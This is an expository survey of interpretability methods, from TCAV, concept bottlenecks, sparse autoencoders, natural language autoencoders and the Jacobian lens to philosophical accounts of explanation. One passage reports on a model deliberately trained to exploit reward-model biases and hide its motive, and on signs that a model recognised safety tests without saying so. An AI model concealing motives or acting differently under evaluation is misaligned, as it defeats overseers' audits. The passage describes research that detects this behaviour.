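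$$2 \times 0.6 + (-1) \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

so a step of length 0.01 towards "striped" would raise the score by about 0.004. For another photograph, the gradient is (0.5, −1), and the sensitivity is

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + (-1) \times 0.8 = -0.5$$

Here the same step would lower the score.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs that have a positive sensitivity. It would be 0.5 for these two photographs, and 0.8 for 100 zebra photographs if 80 of them had positive sensitivities. The sizes of the sensitivities don't affect the score.

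The TCAV score distinguishes the toy networks A and B, which a probe cannot do. The stripe direction is (0.8, 0.6) in both. In A, the "zebra" score is the sum of the activations, so its gradient is (1, 1) and the sensitivity is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 for every photograph. In B, the gradient is (3, −4), so the sensitivity is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The TCAV score is therefore 1 for A and 0 for B.

However, a score of 1 may mean very little. In network A, any vector whose two entries add up to more than zero scores 1, and half of all random directions meet that condition. Researchers therefore retrain the "striped" vector many times, typically 500, each time against a different batch of random images, and compute a TCAV score for each. To find out what vectors without a meaningful concept would score, they can also train vectors to separate one batch of random images from another. In network A, well-estimated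 stripe vectors would score 1 in every run, while the random vectors would score 1 in about half the runs and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.5.

Kim and colleagues use a t-test to check whether a concept's average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, and reject the concept if it doesn't. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. With 500 runs, however, an average of 0.52 could pass the test without being of any practical importance.

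In the experiment with captions written into pictures, the TCAV scores closely matched how accurately each network classified pictures without them, but the experimenters knew beforehand which concepts were relevant.

Later work has found that the TCAV score can be unstable. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved under mild assumptions that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as $N$ grew. They attribute this to photographs with a sensitivity near zero, where a tiny change in the vector can reverse the sensitivity's sign.

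Network B, whose output does not depend on stripes, is an extreme case. If a researcher estimates its stripe direction as (0.81, 0.586) instead of (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is about 0.08 for every photograph, and the TCAV score is 1. If the estimate is (0.79, 0.613), the sensitivity is about −0.08 and the score is 0.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores from many runs with a modest number of images each. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object that dividing a fixed supply of images makes every vector noisier. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve:

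$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha = \text{average of } \Phi(\alpha S(x))$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. With $\alpha = 1$, the two bad estimates for network B give scores of about 0.53 and 0.47 instead of 1 and 0. Under a Gaussian model, $\alpha$ can be chosen so that a single vector trained on all the images gives a score that matches the average from many runs, with no greater variance.

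The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Averaging makes sense for anyone who keeps the original score, because the score's sudden jump at zero causes the problem. Removing the jump leaves less reason to divide the images. Neither remedy makes the concept vector represent the concept named by its label.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show that vectors for the same concept in different layers may affect the output differently. A vector may also encode related concepts or depend on where the concept appears in the image. For example, if all the example images have stripes on the right, the vector may stand for "stripes on the right". In a study of skin-cancer classification, the choice of example images without the concept substantially changed what a vector meant. Kim and colleagues had already found something similar when they sorted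 striped images by a vector for "CEO" and pinstripes ranked highest.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and checking whether vectors for related concepts are as similar as one would expect. More random images would only give a more precise estimate of a direction that still mixes stripes with something else.

A stable TCAV score well above the scores of random vectors shows that small steps along this direction usually raise the class score. It does not show by how much, what else the direction encodes, or what would happen if the stripes were removed entirely.

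### Concept bottleneck models

TCAV can reveal a problem that its user has no way to fix. Kim and colleagues applied it to a model that graded diabetic eye disease and often rated mild cases one grade too high. TCAV showed that, for the mild grade, the model was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of the next grade up. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

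A concept bottleneck model gives users one way to intervene. It first predicts a score for each of a fixed list of concepts, and then predicts the label from those scores alone:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; \hat{c} = (\hat{c}_1, \dots, \hat{c}_m) \;\rightarrow\; \hat{y}$$

The training data must include the correct value of every concept as well as the label. During use, a person can overwrite a wrong concept score, and the second part of the model then recomputes the label.

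A bottleneck might have two concepts, "striped" and "horse-shaped". The "zebra" score is 4 times "striped" plus 3 times "horse-shaped". The "horse" score is 2 times (1 − "striped") plus 3 times "horse-shaped". For a muddy zebra, the model predicts 0.1 for "striped" and 0.9 for "horse-shaped", so "horse" scores 4.5, "zebra" scores 3.1, and the model classifies the animal as a horse. If a zoologist recognises the animal and changes "striped" to 1, "zebra" scores 6.7, "horse" scores 2.7, and the classification changes to zebra.

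*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports that such corrections worked well for grading arthritis from knee X-rays. Supplying the true values of just two concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But some models with similar accuracy gained much less. Corrections helped less when the second part of the model was linear, even though the concept scores were equally accurate. Accurate concepts and labels therefore do not guarantee that a person can improve the output by correcting a concept.

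The labels are expensive. Lee and colleagues describe later models that take their concepts from a knowledge base, a list of common English words or the language model GPT-3. These models score the concepts using another model that compares images with text. This avoids most of the labelling, but without those labels there is no evidence that a score for "striped" agrees with what people call striped.

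### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed concept whitening in 2020 as another way to build concepts into a network. It needs separate sets of example images for each concept, much as TCAV does, but no concept labels for the main training data. The method replaces one of the network's normalisation layers with the transformation

$$a' = Q^\top W(a - \mu)$$

Subtracting the average activations $\mu$ centres the data. The matrix $W$ rescales and mixes the activations so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The matrix $Q$ then rotates the result. Training alternates between improving the classification and adjusting $Q$ so that images of stripes produce high values on one axis, images of grass on another, and so on.

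Bau and colleagues showed that randomly rotating a network's representation can destroy the match between units and concepts without making classification worse. Concept whitening instead chooses a rotation that creates a match. It also addresses a problem that Nicolson and colleagues discuss, which is that concept vectors in an ordinary network can be correlated and therefore hard to tell apart.

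A good result shows that examples of a concept activate its axis strongly and other examples do not. But if striped animals tend to stand on grass, uncorrelated axes for stripes and grass cannot both follow their concepts exactly. The later layers also receive the many axes that have no assigned concept, so the named axes may account for only part of the output.

### Leakage

A concept bottleneck may not fully avoid this last problem. The label depends only on the concept scores, but a score can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage.

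Suppose a model has to distinguish zebras from okapis, which are forest animals with striped legs, and its only concept is "striped". The true value is 1 for both animals, so a bottleneck that passed on only this value could do no better than guess. But if training adjusts both parts of the model together, the first part may learn to give 0.95 to a striped animal on dry grass and 0.75 to one in a forest. The second part can then label anything above 0.85 a zebra. A person would read both scores as a correct "yes", even though the background determines the label. If that person corrects the okapi's score from 0.75 to 1, the label changes from "okapi", which was correct, to "zebra".

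Barbiero and colleagues require that nothing outside the concepts change the output. The okapi model meets this requirement if "concept" means the exact number in the bottleneck, but not if it means the property the user has in mind.

In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues found that models of this kind encoded information beyond the chosen concepts, and that the natural remedies did not fully work. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the hidden code in the okapi example, but also the model's ability to tell the animals apart. With a hundred concepts, the pattern of wrong zeros and ones could still carry information about the background. Training the second part on the true concept values would keep it from learning to use the code, but this may also reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete.

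*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead adds penalties during training meant to limit the surplus information. On photographs of birds, the models' accuracy rose steadily as the experimenters replaced more groups of predicted concepts with the true ones, which the paper takes as evidence of minimal leakage. The steady rise does show that the models use the concepts, and it would be hard to explain if they worked like the okapi model. But a model's average accuracy could rise with every correction even if the model used the background for some labels, so the direct measures of leakage that the paper also reports are better evidence.

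The choice of concepts also matters here. Adding "forest background" to the okapi model's concepts would make the model less likely to encode the background in its score for stripes, and would let the user see that the label depends on the background.

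## Methods that name structure found in the network

Some methods first look for recurring patterns in the activations, and a person or a language model then describes what the examples of each pattern have in common. Researchers using these methods don't need to suspect in advance that the background matters to the okapi model, as they would to add "forest background" to a list of concepts. But the network may not use a pattern that the method finds, and the description may not fit the pattern.

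### Clusters of image patches

In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues proposed automatic concept extraction, which finds concepts for one class of images at a time. To explain "zebra", it divides zebra photographs into patches of similar colour and texture at several scales, so a patch may cover a hoof, a flank or most of the animal. It enlarges each patch to the size of a normal input, fills the area around it with grey, and records the network's activations at a late layer. It then groups patches with similar activations and drops groups that come from very few photographs. Each remaining group supplies the example images for a concept vector, so the method can compute a TCAV score without anyone collecting images of a concept such as stripes.

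The clusters mostly made sense to people. When Ghorbani and colleagues placed a patch from elsewhere among patches from one cluster, participants nearly always identified it. Some of the scores were surprising. For the class "basketball", the players' jerseys scored higher than the ball.

The method, however, separated calm, wavy and shiny water into three concepts, though most people would call all three water. The network may treat them differently, as Hewitt and colleagues would expect of a machine that divides up the world in its own way. But the user has to set the number of clusters in advance, and too high a number will split a group that the network treats as one. The clusters alone don't show which explanation is right. It would help to check whether the three concepts stay separate with fewer clusters, and whether their vectors affect the class scores differently.

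Like LIME, the method can't isolate a property of the whole photograph, such as a sepia tone. A hoof on a plain grey background is also unlike any image in the network's training data.

### Sparse autoencoders

Each patch belongs to only one cluster, but a patch of zebra can be striped, furry and curved at the same time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows for this by rewriting each list of activations $a$ as a sum of several features. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength $f_i$ for each of thousands or even millions of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction $d_i$, a vector of length 1, and adds up the results:

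$$\hat a = c + f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + \dots + f_kd_k$$

Here $c$ is a constant. In the classic design, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_k)$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths. Neither version needs concept labels.

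The first striped photograph in the toy networks has activations (5, 4). Two features that point along the axes rebuild this point exactly with strengths of 5 and 4, a total of 9. A "striped" feature along (0.8, 0.6) and a "horse" feature along (0.71, 0.71) also rebuild it exactly, with strengths of 5 and about 1.41, a total of 6.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the features that match human concepts. But it is slightly lower still for a single "striped horse" feature that points at (5, 4), which needs a strength of 6.40, so for this photograph the objective is best met by merging the two concepts. Over a whole training set, the features learned depend on how often stripes and horses occur together, the size of the dictionary and $\lambda$.

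Most work with SAEs concerns language models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a very small language model and found features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and many other kinds of text. A year later, Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet.

Nobody can inspect 34 million features by hand, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. Bills and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2023 for single units. The model receives excerpts in which a feature is strongly active, with the activation marked on each word, and writes a short description such as "mentions of striped animals". A second model uses only the description to predict how active the feature will be on each word of new excerpts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In a version that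 takes less compute, the second model predicts only which of the new excerpts activate the feature. If ten of twenty excerpts do, and the model sorts eighteen of the twenty correctly, the description scores 0.9.

Such a score can be high even when the description is too broad. If the inactive excerpts come from random web pages, few of them will mention any animal, so "animals" may score nearly as well as "striped animals". Like an overlap score in Network Dissection, even a perfect score doesn't show how later layers use the feature.

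### Unstable dictionaries and random baselines

Many researchers hoped that SAE features would be the units a network computes with. If so, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 on Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta. SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only about 30% of them across runs. SAEs trained with the classic penalty had more features in common across runs than TopK SAEs did.

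The features can also be split into smaller ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions found by a first one, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The toy "striped horse" feature could be split in the same way.

Song and colleagues replied that instability depends partly on design choices. With suitable choices, matched features from separate TopK runs reached an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical directions. This is an improvement, but many features could still have no close match. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. On this view, a feature that appears in only one run may still describe the activations correctly.

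Heap and colleagues raised a different problem in 2025 by training SAEs on language models with random weights. Descriptions of the features these SAEs found scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. A random network has learned no concepts, so a high score can't show that a network has learned any. The scores were probably high because random weights still give different words different activations. An SAE can then find a feature that is active on the word "zebra", and a description of it as "the word zebra" will be accurate.

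This result casts more doubt on the scores than on the features. Heap and colleagues saw signs that trained networks had more abstract features, while features from random networks tended to respond to a particular word whatever its context. Defenders of SAEs can fairly say that the score was meant to check a feature's description, and that the descriptions for the random networks were right. But papers have often presented high scores as evidence that SAEs find meaningful parts of a model, and the scores can't support that claim unless they are compared with scores from a random network.

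In early 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tried the opposite test. They kept the trained language model but fixed part of the SAE at random values, either the features' directions or the part that determines when features are active. These partly random SAEs scored almost as high as fully trained ones on feature descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on reading chosen concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data with known features, ordinary SAEs recovered only 9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variance.

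The baselines were only partly random. Training could still adjust the rest of the SAE, so a feature with a random direction could learn to become active on a sensible set of texts. But if a random direction works as well as a learned one, good scores are weak evidence that the learned direction belongs to the network. Simpler tools also often match SAEs on practical tasks. For both reasons, it is unsafe to treat a feature as the network's own unit without separately testing what it does.

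### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE can only express an activation as a sum of entries from its dictionary, and someone still has to work out what each entry means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, each made from a copy of the language model under study. The verbaliser takes one activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor predicts the vector from those paragraphs alone. If the prediction is accurate, the text must have carried much of the information in the vector.

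Training begins with examples. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to turn them back into activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, while the reconstructor continues to improve. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

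$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original vector, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average over many texts. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the examples and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

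This measure doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The two parts could develop a private code, like the word "lack" that made Gemma's answers shorter. In some early runs without the starting examples, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to have been in the text's ordinary meaning.

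The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the method worked only about half the time. This supports the claim that the model was preparing a rhyme, but it doesn't confirm the rest of the description, which also mentioned a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt.

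The most convincing results came from descriptions that led to something researchers could check elsewhere. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This suggested that the training data might pair prompts translated into English with untranslated responses, and the researchers later found such data.

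A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers first trained it on documents about an invented study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Another language model, acting as an auditor, had to discover the motive behind these habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

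That is a clear advantage, but the auditors still failed in most attempts. The NLA also started from a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its explanations may have drawn on what that model had learned about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as a way to bring out what a model has learned, but it makes it harder to tell whether a given sentence came from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer named individual biases but never mentioned reward models.

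The researchers found that many of the NLA's claims about the input were false and that the error rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. They therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method. The method also takes a lot of computation, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens, or pieces of words, for every activation vector it describes.

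Claims about what a model represents are harder to check than claims about a text. Some NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised a safety test but did not mention this in its answer. The researchers could not verify this directly, so they varied how realistic the tests were and looked at whether the descriptions changed accordingly, which they generally did. The researchers use the resulting rates only to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

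Other researchers later examined how much an NLA depends on its starting examples. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from ordinary summaries written by Claude, and the other from summaries in which Claude was told to make every statement false. In one false summary, of a text about a Latin American textile workshop that broke off at the word "wheat", Claude traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages but still quoted the last word correctly. After training, another model judged whether the NLAs' statements about 1,000 new texts were "plausible", meaning true of the text. This is easier to establish than whether a statement is true of Qwen's computation.

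| Starting summaries | Variance explained, before → after reinforcement learning | Plausible statements, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed the activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. This may be partly because both NLAs usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A third NLA that described only the end of the text still reached 0.67. The false statements may also have varied between texts in regular ways that the reconstructor could learn to use.

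Reinforcement learning removed a sentence about destroying Carthage that the researchers had added to every starting summary. It disappeared early in training because a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation. The reward does not favor correcting a false statement that varies with the input, however, since such a statement can still carry a lot of information about the activation.

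The experiment used a small model and little training data, and larger NLAs seem to be more accurate. For the one trained on Opus 4.6, a judge accepted 64% of claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Yet that NLA explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either of the small ones. A good reconstruction score is therefore not evidence that a description is true. The researchers confirmed the discovery of the mistranslated training data by finding the data, so it doesn't depend on the score.

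### The Jacobian lens

The verbaliser is a large network that can add information that isn't in the activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) read activations with a single matrix for each layer, which leaves far less room for such additions. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table of rates of change.

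A modern language model keeps a vector of activations at every position in a text, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix $W_U$ to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. An older method, the logit lens, applies this matrix to the vector at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the network, but the results are often meaningless in earlier layers, where the same concept may lie along a different direction.

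The Jacobian lens corrects for this change. For each layer $l$, it measures how a tiny change to the vector at position $t$ would affect the final vector at the same position and at later ones, $t'$. It averages these effects over positions and over 1,000 texts:

$$J_l = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}, \qquad t' \ge t$$

The lens then scores every token for a given activation vector $h_l$:

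$$\text{scores} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The highest-scoring tokens form the readout.

Like TCAV, the lens uses rates of change, but it covers the whole vocabulary and averages over many unrelated texts. A high score for "spider" therefore means that activations like this one generally make the model more likely to produce "spider", now or later. In this particular text, the model may not be about to produce the word, and it may not be using the concept.

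*J-Space* (2026), an article on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, uses Google's small open model Gemma to illustrate the difference. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26 of 34. In the Jacobian lens, "spiders" was the top token from layer 22 to layer 24, before words for body parts replaced it.

To test whether a model uses such a concept, Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for another. Each token has its own direction at each layer. If an activation vector has 5 units along the direction for "spider" and 1 along the direction for "ant", the swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. After the swap, it answered "6". Across 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, the swap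 produced the appropriate new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without affecting any middle step. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the middle concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

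Another experiment shows that a readout isn't enough to tell whether a model's output depends on the direction being read. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one and asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. With the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. "Spanish" was in the readout for both tasks, though only the first depended on that direction, much as stripes were equally easy to read from toy networks A and B.

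The lens also accounts for only a small part of the activations. Sparse combinations of its directions never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would. To test how much this part matters, the researchers represented middle concepts by average activations, computed without the lens, and split each average into a part that lens directions could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part, which held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers. Variance is thus a poor guide to what determines an answer, and a description could account for 70% of it while omitting the part that matters. This is another reason for caution about the NLA scores.

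*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a response by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He is persuaded that models store intermediate results in directions that many later computations can read, and that the lens gives approximate access to them. But he expects it to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and he considers it better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them.

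Nanda and two junior colleagues also tried to repeat the work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced several results, including those on shared concepts across languages, but the experiments on rhyme and arithmetic failed. On questions with a middle step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle concept, so they could not rule out that directions such as "France" and "Paris" simply overlap. Nanda thinks the questions may have been too easy, and that the failures may be due to a weaker model or mistakes by his team. For now, the clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's models.

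The lens can only show concepts that have a single token. Gurnee and colleagues note that "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words, and that the readout doesn't show how its words are related. They couldn't make sense of some readouts. The vocabulary can also help. Nanda studied Qwen, which has tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and found that one meaning "what does this mean" tended to appear on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous sentences. When his team pushed the activations away from a group of such tokens, the model recognised puns and wordplay less often. Nanda suspects that English models have similar representations, but a lens limited to their single tokens might not be able to show them.

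## Explanation by laws and explanation by causes

Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in a model's activations, and the model's answer changed. They took this as evidence that the concept "spider" had helped produce the original answer. This assumes that explaining an output means finding out what it depends on. In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers of science held instead that explaining an event means deducing it from a law.

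### Deducing an event from a law

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, set out this view as the deductive-nomological (D-N) model, named after the Greek word for law. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, writes it as an argument:

$$
\begin{array}{l}
L_1, L_2, \dots, L_r \\
C_1, C_2, \dots, C_k \\
\hline
E
\end{array}
$$

The premises $L_1$ to $L_r$ are general laws, $C_1$ to $C_k$ state particular facts, and the conclusion $E$ describes the event. In one of Hempel's examples, the metal lid on a glass jar comes loose when someone holds it under hot water. These facts about the jar and the water, together with a law about how much metal and glass expand when heated, imply that the lid will loosen. To count as an explanation, the deduction must be valid and must need at least one law. The premises must also be true and have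 empirical content.

A flagpole shows that these conditions are not enough. On flat ground, with the sun at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, a pole of height $h$ casts a shadow of length

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

At 45 degrees, $\tan\theta$ is 1, so a 10-metre pole implies a 10-metre shadow. This deduction seems to explain the shadow's length, but the same law also gives $h = s\tan\theta$, so a 10-metre shadow implies a 10-metre pole. The reversed deduction satisfies every condition, yet nobody would say that the pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow.

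The same problem arises in a network. In toy network A, the "zebra" score is the sum of two activations, so activations of 5 and 4 imply a score of 9. A score of 9 and a first activation of 5 just as strictly imply a second activation of 4. But the network computes the score from the activations, so the score can't explain them.

The D-N model also allows irrelevant premises. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John takes them. It follows that John won't become pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. If every striped animal a network receives is a zebra, someone could make the same mistake by explaining the label "zebra" by the animal's stripes when the network responds only to outlines.

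### A trained network's rule as a law

A trained network seems to come with an ideal law, which is that its output is $f(x)$ for every input $x$. Together with the pixels of a photograph, this law always implies the network's label.

The network's rule doesn't look much like a law of nature. Philosophers usually expect such laws to hold everywhere, without referring to particular objects. The rule describes a single piece of software and is true only because training happened to end with certain weights. In this respect it resembles "all the apples in this basket are red", which is true but doesn't explain why any of the apples is red.

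However, the rule about apples would fail if someone added a green apple, since the basket wouldn't turn it red, while the network's rule gives the right output even for photographs that nobody has taken yet. Philosophers often use this difference to separate laws from accidental truths, and by that test the network's rule counts as a law.

Even if we accepted the rule as a law, it would explain little, because the deduction would have to include millions of weights. "The network labels striped, horse-shaped animals as zebras" is a more helpful rule, but it probably has exceptions, so it fails the requirement that premises be true. Hempel also discussed explanations that use statistical laws, which make an event probable rather than certain. The rule that the network labels 95% of striped, horse-shaped animals as zebras could be a premise in such an explanation. But the rule could also hold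 for a network that ignores the stripes.

### What would change under an intervention

Woodward (1997) gives an account that deals with both the direction of explanation and irrelevant premises. On this account, an explanation shows how the event would have been different if something else had been different. It must describe a relation that people could, at least in principle, use to change the outcome. That relation must also be invariant, meaning that it still holds when various other things change.

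If someone cuts the flagpole to 5 metres, its shadow shrinks to 5 metres, as the formula predicts. If someone instead builds a wall 6 metres from the pole, the shadow on the ground shortens to 6 metres. The formula would then imply a 6-metre pole, but the pole is still 10 metres tall. So the pole's height explains the shadow's length, but not the reverse. Similarly, John's pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because he wouldn't become pregnant if he stopped taking them.

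The philosopher Bas van Fraassen offered a possible counterexample in 1980. He imagined a man who chose the height of a tower so that its shadow would fall on a particular terrace. The shadow might seem to explain the height. On Woodward's account, however, the man's plan for the shadow explains the height, and that plan existed before the tower did. A wall built later in front of the terrace would shorten the shadow but not the tower.

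In network A, changing the second activation from 4 to 2 lowers the score from 9 to 7, but overwriting the finished score with 7 leaves the activation at 4. Although we can use the arithmetic to work out either value from the other, the network only computes the score from the activation.

Woodward distinguishes invariance from being a law of nature, so we don't have to decide whether the network's rule is a law. The formula for the shadow fails on a slope and at night, but it still explains shadows on flat ground in sunshine. The network's rule holds when we change the photograph or overwrite activations, but fails once someone retrains the network. It can explain this network's labels, but not those of another network trained on the same photographs. A rule about stripes that held for photographs but failed for drawings would still explain something about the photographs. Unlike the statistical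 rule, it predicts what happens when researchers add or remove stripes, so they can test it.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what goes together when nobody has interfered. Intervention concerns what happens when someone sets a variable to a chosen value. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

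Pearl marks interventions with the word "do". In $p(y \mid h)$, we look only at cases in which the activations happen to be $h$, and ask how probable the output $y$ is among them. In

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$$

an experimenter sets the activations to $\tilde h$, whatever they would otherwise have been.

These two probabilities can be very different. Suppose a network labels animals by their outline, although its activations also carry information about stripes. Half of the photographs show zebras, and the network labels every photograph correctly. Among photographs with a high stripe score, the probability of the label "zebra" is 1. If an experimenter raises the stripe score for every photograph, the network still labels only half of them "zebra", so the probability under the intervention is 0.5.

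*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the three levels to interpretability research and sets the rule that evidence from one level doesn't by itself justify a claim at the next. If the experimenter also knew that nothing else affected both the stripe score and the label, the association between them would be enough to work out the effect, but the outline affects both.

### Sentiment at each level

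Suppose a language model reads film reviews and completes the sentence "Overall, the film was" with "good" or "bad". A probe predicts the sentiment of new reviews from layer 12 activations with 92% accuracy. Joshi and colleagues use this figure for an imaginary probe of this kind, and the other numbers in this example are also invented.

The probe is evidence of association. A linear classifier can extract sentiment, or something closely tied to it such as genre, from layer 12, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information to choose its answer.

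A researcher intervenes by adding a vector $v$, taken from the probe, to the layer-12 activations for 200 reviews. The number of "good" completions rises from 80 to 150, while random vectors of the same length make almost no difference. This is evidence that adding $v$ makes "good" more likely for reviews like these. It doesn't show that $v$ represents only sentiment, that no other vector would have the same effect, or that the method would work on restaurant reviews. The totals also don't show how individual reviews were affected. Perhaps 70 completions changed to "good", or perhaps 90 did and 20 changed to "bad".

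For the counterfactual level, take one review: "The plot is thin, but I laughed all the way through." The model wrote "good". Someone claims that it would have written "bad" if it had taken this review as negative. Pearl evaluates such claims in three steps:

1. Use what actually happened to infer any unobserved factors that influenced the result.
2. Change the variable in question.
3. Work out the new result with those factors held fixed.

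Joshi and colleagues argue that editing activations performs only the middle step. The other steps require a structural model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others. They conclude that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are supported only by interventional evidence.

This conclusion seems too strict for some claims about networks. In medicine, nobody can go back and withhold a drug from a patient who has already taken it, and unmeasured facts about the patient may have affected the outcome. But a network's weights fully specify how its activations produce its output. The researcher can record the input and any random numbers, and run the same review again with only the layer-12 activations changed. If the model writes "bad", the researcher knows what it would have written for that review with those activations. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open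 question when replacing activations amounts to a counterfactual test.

The difficulty returns when the claim is about a concept. "If it had taken the review as negative" doesn't specify a list of activations. The researcher could reverse the review's position along $v$ and leave everything else alone, or copy all of layer 12 from a negative review, and the two edits might give different answers. To choose between them, the researcher needs to know how the concept corresponds to the activations. Tests of causal abstraction examine this correspondence.

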